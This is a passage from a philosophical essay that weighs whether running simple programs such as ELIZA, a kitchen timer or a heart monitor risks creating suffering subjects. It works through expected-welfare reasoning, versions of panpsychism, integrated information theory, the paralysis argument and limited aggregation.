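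The strict reading is hard to reconcile with the asymmetry itself. Narveson's couple, who would have a healthy and cheerful child, were free to have one or not. No actual couple can be certain that their child would be healthy and cheerful, so on the strict reading nobody would ever have that freedom. The expected-welfare reading preserves it for ordinary parents, which is a good reason to think that this reading is closer to what most defenders of the asymmetry mean.

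Concern for actual victims doesn't support condemning ELIZA while excusing parents, because procreation is practically certain to produce victims and ELIZA most likely never will. If a thousand couples each run an independent 1% risk of having a miserable child, the chance that at least one child is miserable is 99.996%. Similar runs of ELIZA probably either all produce a victim or all produce none, because the same general facts about consciousness apply to all of them. If so, with p = 0.006 and even odds that a sentient run is miserable, a million runs have a 99.7% chance of producing no victims and a 0.3% chance of producing a million.

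### When the average is negative

The expected-welfare reading removes the reason against a run only if average welfare isn't negative. We assumed even odds because we can't tell pleasure from pain in such simple systems, but a pessimist might think that a sentient program is slightly more likely to suffer than to be happy, or that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. This table again uses p = 0.006 and assumes that any subject's life is either good or bad.

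| Assumption | Strict reading, a million runs | Expected-welfare reading, a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds, equal intensity (q = 0.5, s = g = 1) | −3,000 | 0 |
| A bad life slightly more likely (q = 0.501, s = g = 1) | −3,006 | −12 |
| A bad life somewhat more likely (q = 0.55, s = g = 1) | −3,300 | −600 |
| Even odds, pain twice as intense (q = 0.5, s = 2, g = 1) | −6,000 | −3,000 |

In the last row, the expected-welfare reading gives the same result as the strict reading did with even odds and equal intensity. So a moderate pessimist can reject premise 4 and still have as strong a reason against running ELIZA as the one in the original computation argument.

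The second row shows a weakness in the expected-welfare reading. Raising the probability of a bad life from 0.5 to 0.501 creates a reason equivalent to 12 certain bad lives, while lowering it to 0.499 creates none. Nobody can estimate this probability to even one decimal place. The same changes hardly matter under the strict reading, because the total only moves between 2,994 and 3,006. But the strict reading is stable because it ignores anything we might learn about a program's chances of happiness, even strong evidence that the program would enjoy itself.

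Pessimism would have to cover every program to restore the conclusion that there is a reason against *every* run. If pain and pleasure were equally likely, a general belief that pain is more intense than pleasure would be enough. But if we hold that belief, we get it from our own lives and those of other animals. We can't say how a program's worst moments compare with its best, for the same reasons we couldn't locate its zero point.

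Pessimism about particular programs is easier to defend. On Daswani and Leike's measure, the simulated mouse tends to be unhappy if it has learned the value of the best policy but keeps blundering. Suppose we have 10% credence in that measure and otherwise think that pleasure and pain are equally likely and equally intense. The blundering mouse's expected welfare is then slightly negative, so the expected-welfare reading gives us a reason not to run it. A mouse that knows its maze perfectly and always makes the best move has an expected welfare of zero, so that reading gives no reason against running it. The strict reading gives a reason not to run either mouse.

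## Comparing a running program with an idle machine, with and without panpsychism

If nobody runs ELIZA, the laptop may sit idle, index its files, or stay switched off. The computation argument assumes that none of these alternatives involves suffering. Premise 5 seems to allow this, because leaving a program off gives nobody a complaint about never having existed. The premise is hard to fault, but it applies only to subjects who never exist. If an idle laptop has miserable subjects, they exist and have grounds to complain that nobody ran something else.

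So we need to work out a difference:

D = (expected suffering if the program runs) − (expected suffering if it doesn't).

With p = 0.006, even odds and a bad life of badness 1, the reason against running ELIZA came to 0.003, which equals D only if the second term is zero.

An idle laptop is usually still doing something. Some older operating systems filled idle time with an empty loop. Newer ones mostly halt the processor until something needs attention, and many save housekeeping, such as indexing, for when the user is away. ELIZA spends nearly all its time waiting for a keystroke, so a laptop running it may do less than one that nobody is using. About 0.0017 of ELIZA's 0.006 probability of being conscious came from a theory on which a loop might be enough for consciousness. If an idle laptop's empty loop also gets 0.0017, and ELIZA takes the loop's place, D falls from 0.003 to about 0.0021.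 If the housekeeping is more likely to be conscious than ELIZA, D is negative, and we have a reason to run ELIZA for the sake of any subject the indexing might create, unless the indexing is only postponed.

### The versions of panpsychism

Panpsychism was given earlier as a reason to think simple programs might be conscious, but it also strengthens the case that the idle laptop might be. Roelofs and Kuske note that the fundamental things panpsychists take to be conscious may be as small as electrons or as large as the whole universe. Panpsychists agree that people are conscious too, but they disagree about things between particles and people.

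| Version | What is conscious besides the fundamental things | Does running a program create a subject? |
|---|---|---|
| Particles and animals | Whole humans and other animals | No |
| Biopsychist | Living organisms | No |
| Inspired by integrated information theory | The most tightly integrated systems | Rarely, since it depends on the hardware |
| Universalist | Every object and every collection of objects | No, since the collections already exist |
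| Functional | Whatever has the right organisation, such as a global workspace | Yes, if the program has that organisation |

The universalist row follows from counting every collection of particles as a subject. Universalists usually defend this by arguing that no sharp, non-arbitrary line separates systems unified enough to be conscious from the rest. Three particles form seven collections (three singles, three pairs and a trio), and n particles form 2ⁿ − 1. Running ELIZA moves charge around a chip but creates no new subjects, because the same particles form the same collections before, during and after the run. A universalist could reply that a process is a thing in its own right and that each run is a new one, but then whatever the laptop does when idle also creates new subjects.

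Biopsychists think only living organisms maintain themselves in a way that makes them subjects. One of them, the philosopher Freya Mathews, argues that nothing matters to a guided missile because it has no ends of its own, and she could say the same of a timer. In functional versions, the condition for being a subject comes from ordinary theories of consciousness. One candidate is the flexible learning that some researchers find in vertebrates, octopuses and insects but not in jellyfish. ELIZA doesn't learn at all, and a small agent in a maze learns only one narrow task.

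On most versions of panpsychism, running ELIZA doesn't change how many subjects there are. The asymmetry is about creating lives, so it doesn't apply, and only our ordinary duties not to harm existing beings remain. Panpsychism also supports premise 1 less than it seemed to, because it gives us reason to think something in the computer is conscious, but p is the chance that the *run* creates a subject.

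Running a program does create some new particles. Electrons last, but a warm laptop emits photons, the particles of light and radiant heat, and radiating a joule of heat at room temperature takes roughly 10²⁰ of them. A panpsychist who counts photons as subjects therefore can't claim that running a program creates no new subjects. But heating the water for a mug of tea takes about 80,000 joules, more than a battery-powered kitchen timer uses in ten years, so a concern about creating photons would apply more strongly to making tea than to running the timer.

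### What we might do to an electron

Gottlieb and Fischer deny that electrons matter too little to worry about. How much welfare a being can have depends on how well or badly it can fare at any one time and on how long it lives. An electron's feelings may be extremely faint, but it lasts as long as the universe and may have them without a break. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or some 170 million human lifetimes of 80 years. An electron that had felt a hundred-millionth as much as we do at each moment since the universe began would already have had more welfare, good or bad, than any of us ever will.

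Gottlieb and Fischer's solution relies on our ignorance of how our actions affect electrons' welfare. Everything we do changes the paths of countless electrons, but this may not make any electron's life better or worse. Their most promising example of affecting an electron's welfare is pair annihilation, in which an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, meet and become a pair of photons. This looks like killing the electron. If death is bad for us when it deprives us of a good future and good when it spares us a bad one, annihilation could be good or bad for the electron.

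They see three problems with this. Epicureans may be right that death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. The fundamental things may be something other than electrons, whose welfare we can't affect. The most serious problem is that we have no idea whether electrons fare well or badly, so we can't tell whether annihilation harms or benefits them.

We know even less about what happens to an electron's welfare when a program nudges it through a transistor. If a possible benefit makes up for an equally likely and large harm, D is zero. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens whom nothing we do could ever reach, who would deserve our concern but be irrelevant to our decisions. Plants would be different, since if they were conscious we would presumably have a better idea of when we were harming them. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that panpsychism probably has little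 practical significance. One objection is that, with so many electrons at stake, we should spend heavily on finding out what is good for them. They reply that nobody knows how to begin, and that only a controversial, maximising approach to decisions would require us to try at such low odds.

Roelofs and Kuske call this outcome merely "disquieting", since a vast realm of beings would matter while we carried on as before. They classify the possible implications of panpsychism as conservative if they change nothing, radical if they overturn everyday ethics, and moderate if they make a real difference within familiar limits, and they expect mostly moderate ones. Many panpsychists link life or nervous systems to the combining of consciousness or to the feelings that matter morally. For them, panpsychism might strengthen the case for moral concern about animals and extend some concern to plants.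 Roelofs and Kuske describe the average panpsychist as confident about insects and unsure about plants, and give no similar reason to be concerned about a laptop. They think panpsychists need less evidence than others to count something as a unified subject, but if a laptop qualifies, it probably did so before anyone started ELIZA.

### Subjects between particles and animals

The version of panpsychism in which only particles and whole animals are conscious gives the least support to the computation argument, but it may be the hardest to defend. Coleman (2025) argues against it in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, partly through an imagined letter from Vincent, who believes he is Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent adds colours to edges and detects faces whenever Coleman opens his eyes. He has no say in what he sees and can't act on any of it, so he regards himself as a slave. He isn't in pain,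 but he suspects Coleman's pain circuits are worse off.

Coleman argues that panpsychists can exclude Vincent only with an ad hoc rule. The natural rule is that a new subject appears when a system is complex enough. But the human visual cortex has four to six billion neurons and a cat's brain has about 300 million, so a complexity threshold high enough to exclude Vincent would exclude the cat too. A rule that made an exception for brain regions, just to exclude Vincent but not the cat, would give up one of panpsychism's attractions, the idea that minds grow more sophisticated as physical structures do.

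If complexity is what counts, a modern computer chip with billions of transistors might have a subject too. But the chip is just as complex when it is idle. Vincent exists whatever Coleman chooses to look at, and Coleman's choices only change what Vincent has to process. Running ELIZA would likewise only change what the chip's subject has to process. We would have to ask whether that change made the subject better or worse off, which is the question we couldn't answer for electrons.

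Having a child, by contrast, would create many subjects like Vincent, who is unsure whether his life is worth living. If such lives are bad, the strict reading counts them against every birth. Coleman thinks some physicalist theories also suggest that brain regions have their own consciousness, so rejecting panpsychism may not avoid this result.

### Integrated information

Panpsychists who think that only particles and highly integrated systems are conscious base this view on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. He identifies consciousness with integrated information (Φ). Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's present state determines about its own past and future, beyond what its parts determine separately.

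Suppose that two switches, A and B, copy each other's setting at every step. If we know both present settings, we know both of the next ones, which is two bits of information. If we cut the connection, neither switch's present setting gives any information about its own next one, so the two bits belong to the whole. Now suppose that each switch keeps its own setting. Together they still determine two bits, but we lose nothing by treating them separately, so Φ is zero. The current version of the theory uses a more complicated measure, but it also compares a whole with its parts after a cut.

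Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it. Roelofs and Kuske mention a water molecule that is conscious while it floats in the air but not once a brain has absorbed it. In the panpsychist version, the fundamental things are conscious regardless, and the rule only determines when their consciousness combines. A plant probably wouldn't count as a subject, because each of its cells is more integrated than the whole plant.

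Φ depends on how physical parts affect one another, so a chip's Φ is calculated from its circuits and not its software. In 2024, Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues illustrated this with a toy computer of more than a hundred units, programmed to reproduce exactly what a network of four units did. The network formed a single integrated system, but the computer split into many small ones, each with little integrated information. They concluded that a computer could imitate a person's behaviour, perhaps even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the person's experience.

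If they are right, a laptop might contain many tiny subjects, but ELIZA wouldn't add one of its own. The circuits could affect one another in much the same ways whether the laptop was running a program or idle. On this theory, a circuit can contribute to a subject while inactive, as long as it could respond. D is therefore close to zero for any program, whether it is a timer or a simulation of a human brain. It may not be exactly zero, because Φ depends partly on the circuits' state, and many processors cut power to sections they aren't using. Switching the laptop on would make a much larger difference, since unpowered circuits can't respond to anything.

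The theory is far from established, and in 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. It lowers our overall estimate of D only in proportion to our credence in it. If we gave it 10% credence and otherwise put D at 0.003, our overall estimate would be 0.0027.

### A cup of tea that counts down

The computation argument is strongest if consciousness depends on how a process is organised, so that running the right program is enough for it. ELIZA's organisation, and any subject that depends on it, would then exist only while the program runs. Both a functional panpsychist and someone who thinks that particles feel nothing can accept this. But some philosophers have argued that every object runs every program all the time. Hilary Putnam gave a proof of something like this in 1988, and John Searle claimed that the molecules in the wall behind him could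 count as running the word processor WordStar.

To see how this could be, take a timer that counts down from 3 and a cup of tea that cools beside it.

| Minutes | Timer | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 80 °C |
| 5 | 2 | 70 °C |
| 10 | 1 | 62 °C |
| 15 | 0 | 56 °C |

If we let 80 °C stand for 3, 70 °C for 2 and so on, the tea counts down just as the timer does. Putnam argued that any object passes through a series of states that we can match with the states of any program. If matching states is enough to run a program, the idle laptop is already running ELIZA and every other program, and so is the table under it. Any subjects that programs can create then exist whatever we do, so D is zero. Putnam took this to count against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. We could instead conclude that matching states isn't enough to run a program.

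Chalmers took the second option in a 1996 reply. He required the match to hold for states the object might have been in, as well as those it actually goes through. ELIZA would have answered differently if the user had typed something else, but the tea cools the same way whatever the user types. This requirement doesn't exclude the countdown, because tea that started at 70 °C would still have gone on to 62 °C. Chalmers granted that any object with something like a clock and a dial can match any simple program that takes no input. He therefore also required a program's state to have separate components, each with its own physical counterpart, and those counterparts to affect one another as the program specifies.

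A computer might store the timer's number as two binary digits, so that the countdown goes 11, 10, 01, 00. The right-hand digit changes at every step, and the left-hand digit changes only if the right-hand one was 0. To run this program, an object needs two parts, one of which responds to the other in this way. The tea as we described it has only a temperature, so it can't run the program.

If Chalmers is right, an idle laptop doesn't run ELIZA, so starting the program adds something new. D is then pqs minus the expected suffering of whatever the laptop would have run instead. But anyone who thinks the timer contains a subject merely because it passes through the states 3, 2, 1 and 0 must also find one in every cooling cup of tea. To treat the timer as special, they must appeal to its internal structure.

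### Cooking and walking

This version of the argument also applies to cooking and walking, which involve many computations in Tomasik's broad sense. Water in a simmering pan circulates as it heats and cools. An oven with a thermostat has the loop of perception and action that Herzog and his co-authors found in a pair of neurons. Walking relies on loops between the muscles and the spinal cord. If a bare loop is enough to give ELIZA a credence of 0.0017, it is hard to see why these loops should get a credence of zero, although they lack a feature that some other theory might require. So if we have a reason not to run ELIZA, we probably also have a reason not to cook or walk.

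A defender of the argument might accept this and recommend sitting still, but someone who sits still has a heartbeat, and her brain uses almost as much energy as when she is working. Leaving the soup alone also lets bacteria multiply. In good conditions, a bacterium can divide every twenty minutes, so one in a warm pan could have 2³⁰ descendants, about a billion, after ten hours. On the biopsychist view, each of them may be a subject. If their lives are bad, we have a reason to boil the soup or put it in the fridge.

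Every option may therefore carry some risk of creating subjects that suffer. This is a bigger problem for premise 6b, which forbids any risk of creating a bad life, than for the rest of the argument. If every option carries some risk, 6b rules them all out, including doing nothing. Premise 3 can still guide the choice, because it makes the strength of a reason depend on the size of the risk. But it then implies that we should choose the option with the least expected suffering, and in many cases we don't know whether that is running the program or leaving it off.

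### Ought we to do as little as possible?

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, also reach the conclusion that we should do almost nothing, but they regard it as absurd and use it against two principles that many moral philosophers accept. One is that our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons to provide equal benefits. The other is that they are stronger than our reasons against merely allowing an equal harm.

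Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay other drivers, some of whom conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can decide which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg, so your trip may lead to the birth of somebody who would not otherwise have existed, and who will go on to affect other people and other conceptions. Using figures for American motorists, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that the average driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents involve a death, which makes about one fatal accident for every hundred motorists. Your trip will also prevent accidents, and you have no reason to expect it to cause more than it prevents.

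They compare this to rolling magic dice that will either save a life or kill someone. You can't predict which, and you will earn a dollar either way. Standard versions of the two principles imply that you shouldn't roll them, because the chance of saving a life doesn't offset the chance of killing. If so, you shouldn't drive either. People will still have accidents if you stay at home, but you will merely have allowed them.

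The computation argument similarly doesn't let equal chances of happiness and misery cancel. But MacAskill and Mogensen's argument works even if benefits have some weight, whereas premise 4 gives happiness none. If harms count one and a half times as much as benefits, the weighting we tried for Beckers's blame and praise, an even chance of a harm or a benefit of size 1 has a value of −0.25. If harms count even slightly more than benefits, complete ignorance about which will result is therefore enough to give a reason against acting.

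This threatens Gottlieb and Fischer's solution, which relied on possible harms and benefits to electrons cancelling out. A gram of silicon contains about 3 × 10²³ electrons. Suppose that running a program is equally likely to make each of them better or worse off by 10⁻²⁰, on a scale where a bad life has a value of −1. With the same weighting, the expected value is −0.25 × 10⁻²⁰ × 3 × 10²³ = −750. Someone who weighs harms this way would have a far stronger reason not to run the program than we found for not creating a miserable ELIZA.

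Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that if our behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as we can tell, running a program makes no electron more likely to suffer than leaving the laptop idle does. On this view, the harms we cause by running the program would count no more than the harms we allow by leaving the laptop idle, so we would have no reason to prefer either option.

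MacAskill and Mogensen consider a related reply, that an act is justified if it makes nobody worse off in expectation and somebody better off. Their counterexample is a town that buys an ambulance whose software will run over a pedestrian when this is necessary to save a larger number of passengers. Everyone in the town might be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong to use it. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt Unruh's view as well. The objection is weaker when applied to electrons, because the town knows how its ambulance would kill someone, but we can't describe anything a program would do to hurt an electron.

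Unruh's reply is less helpful if a run creates a new subject, because that subject would face some risk of misery if we ran the program and none if we didn't. We can't dismiss ELIZA's possible subject just because it doesn't exist yet and so has no prior risk for us to increase. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* similarly suggests that each possible person has only a very weak claim before we act because she will almost certainly never exist. But the commenter doubts that this can explain what is wrong with breeding animals for factory farms, where we don't know which animals will exist but can be confident that their lives will be bad.

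The essay itself argues that deontologists (who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results) are committed to paralysis only if they are also committed to anti-natalism. Having a child, like driving to the shops, causes an unpredictable mixture of harms and benefits, and most deontologists think that having children is permissible. One option the essay offers them is a different view of causation. If you cut off a bank robber in traffic and the robbery goes differently as a result, you caused the robbery that took place in one sense, but perhaps not in the sense that matters morally. This may be a good defence for someone who drives to the supermarket, but it is a poor one for someone who starts ELIZA, because if the program has a subject, starting it creates that subject directly.

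MacAskill and Mogensen also consider whether doing nothing amounts to merely allowing harm. In a case they borrow from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, you do more than allow her to die. They regard the case as unusual, but leaving a laptop idle may be a little like it. If you switched the laptop on, you started the idle loop, so any suffering in it is partly your doing. D stays at 0.0021 if the suffering is your doing, but rises to about 0.0026 if you merely allowed it and allowed suffering counts half as much.

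## Weighing the possible suffering against what the program is for

Suppose that an idle laptop contains no suffering and that the strict reading is right, so there is a reason of strength pqs against every run of ELIZA. According to premise 6a, nothing ever outweighs that reason, so every run is wrong. To test 6a, we need to know how much good a program would have to do to outweigh the reason against running it.

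### The break-even rule

If benefits can outweigh the reason against a run, then running the program is permissible when

B > pqs,

where B is the benefit to existing people, minus any costs to them, such as electricity. If the idle machine might suffer too, D replaces pqs. On the expected-welfare reading, we also subtract the subject's possible happiness from pqs, which at even odds leaves nothing to outweigh.

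Defenders of the asymmetry can accept a trade-off like this, and its outcome may be worse for existing people. In one of Thomas's cases, Adam, who again stands for the present generation, gives up a little welfare so that three people with good lives will exist instead of three others with slightly bad lives. Thomas thinks the complaints of people with bad lives could easily outweigh Adam's.

To apply the rule, we have to measure benefits and suffering in the same units, and seconds of pain will do. Suppose that if a program is conscious, there is an even chance that it spends an hour-long run in pain as intense as a person's severe toothache. With a credence of 0.006, the expected pain is

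0.006 × ½ × 3,600 seconds = 10.8 seconds.

The other rows use a lower chance of suffering and a lower credence. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| Credence that the program is conscious (p) | Chance that it suffers if conscious (q) | Expected pain in one hour's run | Expected pain in a billion program-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 1/2 | 11 seconds | 342 years |
| 0.006 | 1/20 | 1.1 seconds | 34 years |
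| One in a million | 1/2 | 2 milliseconds | 21 days |

The 11 seconds is an expected value. With the figures in the top row, there is a 99.7% chance that nobody suffers and a 0.3% chance that somebody has a toothache for the whole hour. The break-even rule treats this gamble as equal to 11 seconds of certain pain. The assumption about intensity is also pessimistic, since any feelings in a program this simple might be far fainter than ours. If they were a thousandth as intense, every figure in the last two columns would be a thousand times smaller.

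### A hospital monitor and a screensaver

Consider a program that tracks a hospital patient's heartbeat and sounds an alarm if it becomes dangerous. Suppose that each hour, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the alarm saves the patient's life and the patient lives another 30 years. The expected benefit of an hour of monitoring is about 2.6 hours of life. If a person would accept a minute of the toothache to gain an extra hour of life, each hour of monitoring is worth about 158 seconds of that pain.

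If we use the credence for ELIZA, for lack of a better one, the benefit is almost 15 times the expected suffering. With a credence of one in a million, it is about 88,000 times as large. The monitor would fail the test only if our credence that it was conscious exceeded roughly 9%. So 6a is false unless the possible suffering is much worse, or much more likely, than we have assumed.

Screensavers once protected older screens from permanent ghost images, but most modern screens can switch off instead. For a screensaver running in an empty office, B is therefore zero, or slightly negative because of the electricity, so any positive pqs makes the run wrong. If somebody walks past and briefly enjoys the pattern, and that enjoyment is enough to offset a tenth of a second of pain, the run passes at one in a million but fails at 0.006.

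Shiller and colleagues warn that if we wrongly believe AI systems to be conscious, we may favour things that don't matter over people and animals that do. Switching off the heart monitor to spare it suffering would be a clear example. Leaving the screensaver off would deprive people of very little, even if it was never conscious.

About 1,140 laptops, each running 300 processes for eight hours a day, would reach a billion program-hours in a year. At the credence given to ELIZA's sentience, that means 342 years of expected pain. But benefits usually grow with scale too, as they did for the timer that saved a million dinners. On the same assumptions, a billion hours of useful heart monitoring would offset about 5,000 years of pain. The balance changes only when extra runs bring smaller benefits. A second monitor on the same patient would add almost nothing to the patient's safety, but might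 bring as much risk of suffering as the first.

### What counts as one program

The laptop calculation assumed that each process contains one possible subject that exists as long as the process is open. Many background processes spend nearly all their time waiting. If a process is active for only a thousandth of each hour, and any feelings occur only then, the expected pain at the credence used for ELIZA falls from 11 seconds per hour to 11 milliseconds.

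Other ways of counting increase the total. In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses "suffering subroutines", a term he coined in 2011. A subroutine is a set of instructions that performs one task, such as sorting a list, when another part of the program calls it. Tomasik uses the word more broadly for any part of a larger system that might have its own welfare. If a program can be a subject, its subroutines may be subjects too.

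Suppose the heart monitor's software has a main routine that always runs and 99 subroutines that take turns, with exactly one active at any moment. Suppose also that we assign each possible subject the same credence and the same chance of suffering as ELIZA.

| Possible subjects | Hours of possible pain | Expected pain per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The program as a whole | 1 | 11 seconds |
| The program, and each subroutine while it is active | 2 | 22 seconds |
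| The program, and each subroutine the whole time | 100 | 18 minutes |

The monitor's benefit, worth 158 seconds, outweighs the suffering on the first two counts but not on the third. With a credence of one in a million, the suffering on the third count is worth only 0.18 seconds, and the benefit easily outweighs it. Treating all subroutines equally is generous to mundane software, however. Tomasik thinks that subroutines resembling animals would matter orders of magnitude more, even per unit of computation. He also says that present-day software doesn't move him much.

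Another problem is deciding where one subroutine ends and another begins. Tomasik imagines a program that counts the words in a file and requests a web page. Even if its programmer never divided these tasks into separate routines, the program may contain two implicit ones. The software that translates a program into machine instructions sometimes copies a subroutine into the code that uses it, and it would be strange if this removed a possible subject. But if anything that takes inputs and produces outputs counts as a subroutine, so does every part of the universe, such as Tomasik's body without his nose. Most of these groupings exist whether or not we run a program, as do a universalist panpsychist's collections of particles.

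How we count can even change whether a program seems to do well or badly. Tomasik describes 20 processes that write to the same part of a hard disk, one after another. If each "wants" its own pattern to stay there, at least 19 are frustrated, but if each merely "wants" the disk to hold some pattern, all 20 are satisfied until the disk fails.

He suggests averaging the values that rival interpretations give, weighting each by its plausibility, with the plausibilities adding up to 1. If killing a video-game enemy counts as frustrating its goals, that might have a value of −100, but the enemy is so simple that this interpretation has very low plausibility. If the plausibility is one in ten million and every other interpretation gives a value of zero, the average is −0.00001. An average can never be worse than its worst term, so we can't make one system's suffering grow without limit by thinking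 of more interpretations. We could still be wrong about how many systems there are to average over.

In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that makes it look hard to count systems even when we agree on all the physical facts. In it, a brain is made of conducting wires. While the brain is working, somebody slides an insulator lengthwise down the middle of every wire, so that two thinner brains carry out the same process side by side. Many people doubt that this doubles the amount of experience, since the brain wouldn't notice anything, but Bostrom thinks the insulator makes an important difference. The question would matter for some safety-critical computers, which run the same program on several processors and compare the results. If each processor has its own subject, using three instead of one triples the possible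 suffering.

### One pain, two subjects

Suppose the monitor and one of its subroutines are both subjects, and the subroutine's pain is also part of the monitor's pain. We could count the pain once because there is only one painful experience, or twice because two subjects have it. Integrated information theory avoids the problem because it rules out overlapping conscious systems, but most other theories don't.

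A rare human case suggests how one experience might matter differently to two people. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head, and a bridge of tissue between their brains seems to let sensations pass from one to the other. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her tongue while Krista was eating it. The twins might have had two similar tastes. But if they shared a single taste, it was pleasant for Krista and unpleasant for Tatiana, so how good or bad it was depended on the rest of each twin's mind.

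The same would be true of two friends who could both feel a single hand. If somebody hit it with a hammer, each friend would have her own fear, anger and memory of the blow, so it seems right to count both friends' suffering even if they shared the sensation. Counting both subjects is less plausible when they share almost everything. Suppose your whole body is conscious, and so is your body minus any one of its cells. A larger person would then contain more conscious subjects than a smaller one, but hitting the larger person's hand with a hammer wouldn't be worse for that reason.

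A program as simple as a timer would have little mental life beyond any pain it might feel, so it and its subroutine would overlap almost completely. This favours counting the pain once, which would bring the 22 seconds in the table back to 11 if all the subroutines' pains were also the program's. But counting it once fits poorly with the usual explanation of the asymmetry, which is based on complaints, because if two subjects share a pain, it is natural to think that each has a complaint. A defender of the asymmetry could answer that they share the complaint as well as the pain, but would then need to explain why the two friends don't.

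Tomasik raises a similar question about a "China brain", in which the citizens of China use telephones to imitate a conscious brain. He asks whether the whole system's welfare, if it is conscious too, should count for as much as one citizen's or more, and he finds the question really confusing. He notes elsewhere that the citizens could be miserable while the brain they imitated was happy. In that case there would be different experiences to count, so the argument for counting only once would not apply.

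### Risks to someone who cannot consent

The patient benefits from the heart monitor, but the risk of suffering falls on any subject the monitor's program might create. People often accept risks for themselves, and doctors sometimes treat unconscious patients for the patients' own good. But a program's subject can't agree to the run beforehand, and it doesn't benefit from the alarm.

We are usually reluctant to impose risks on people who can't consent when only others will benefit. Rules on medical research with children, for example, generally limit risks much more strictly when the children have no prospect of benefiting. But these rules don't ban all such studies, and some everyday activities impose risks on people who can't consent without needing special permission. A driver, for instance, slightly endangers every baby in a pram along her route.

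One way to allow for the lack of consent is to give the possible suffering extra weight:

B > k × pqs,

where k is greater than 1. At ELIZA's credence, the heart monitor passes the test for any k up to about 15, and with a credence of one in a million it passes for any k up to about 88,000. Someone could say that no finite k is large enough, but she would then have to condemn the driver as well. The baby might benefit from living in a society with cars, which the monitor's subject can't, but it is hard to believe that this turns a complete prohibition into a permission.

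Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, gives a reason to be uneasy about weighing suffering against benefits at all. Under contractualism, we must act on principles that no one could reasonably reject, so we must answer each individual's objections and cannot simply add up benefits. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risks. If we judge objections by each person's prospects before we act, the monitor's possible subject can object to a small chance of pain. If we judge them by what actually happens, a subject who suffers can object to a full hour of pain.

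Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds problems with judging by prospects and with judging by outcomes. The first gives moral importance to irrelevant information about people's identities, and the second has counterintuitive results in some cases where a society imposes risks on its members. He proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they have to live with. The monitor's subject doesn't exist before the run, so it never lives with a risk in the ordinary sense, and its strongest objection would be to the pain itself. A patient whose life depended on the alarm would still have a stronger objection to leaving the monitor off, but somebody who enjoyed the screensaver for a second wouldn't have a stronger objection to leaving the screensaver off.

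### When small claims don't count

Even if benefits can outweigh suffering, tiny benefits may not outweigh one person's serious suffering, however many people receive them. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from the common judgements that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but one person from death rather than any number of people from a very minor harm. Views that accept both are known as limited or partial aggregation.

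*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's version. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to our help. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We then add up the relevant claims, giving stronger ones more weight, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total. In Hart's example, a view of this kind implies that we should save a man called Jones rather than let any number of fans watch the World Cup without interruption.

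To apply this to programs, suppose, again only for illustration, that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor. Suppose also that we weight each claim by its probability. The patient's claim to the heart monitor is then worth 158 seconds of pain. The possible subject's claim against it is worth 11 seconds at the credence used for ELIZA and 2 milliseconds at a credence of one in a million.

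At a credence of one in a million, the subject's claim is far too weak to be relevant. Limited aggregation doesn't add up irrelevant claims, so it makes no difference whether the software contains one possible subject or a thousand. Limited aggregation therefore solves the problem of counting subroutines, at least for programs with important uses. The problem remains at ELIZA's credence, where the subject's claim is 11 seconds, about a fifteenth of the patient's 158. Claims of that size are relevant, and a hundred of them would together outweigh the patient's.

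The same threshold can also count against a program. Suppose we know that running a kitchen timer would cause somebody an hour of agony, and that each user gains a convenience worth as much as avoiding 20 seconds of that agony. Because 20 seconds is less than a hundredth of an hour, the users' claims would be irrelevant, and it would be wrong to run the timer however many people used it. On the plain break-even rule, 181 users would be enough to justify it.

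We never know this about a real timer, so a defender of limited aggregation has to say how it applies to risks. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues that preventing a small risk that many people will suffer a serious harm should sometimes take priority over sparing a few people who would certainly suffer the same harm. The most popular ways of extending limited aggregation to risk rule this out. This matters for software because similar runs probably either all produce victims or all produce none. If we have a credence of one in a million that the program is sentient, and even odds that it suffers if it is, a billion runs carry a chance of one in two million that a billion subjects suffer. Francis's argument gives us some reason to take that kind of risk seriously, though he claims only that we should sometimes give it priority.

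### A thousand permissible runs

The main difficulty for limited aggregation arises when we make many decisions. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that such views lead to unacceptable verdicts once we consider risk and repeated choices.

Suppose a thousand different programs each have one user and one possible subject, and the subjects' chances of suffering are independent. Each user gains a convenience worth 20 seconds of pain, and each subject has a 0.3% chance of an hour of agony. If we reduce claims in proportion to their probability, every run is permissible, because 20 seconds outweighs 0.3% of an hour, which is about 11 seconds. But the chance that at least one subject suffers is about 95%. If we knew in advance that one would, and had to choose between running all the programs and running none, a user's 20 seconds would be irrelevant beside the victim's hour,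 and we would have to run none. So we may run each program, although we would almost certainly condemn running all of them if we knew the outcome.

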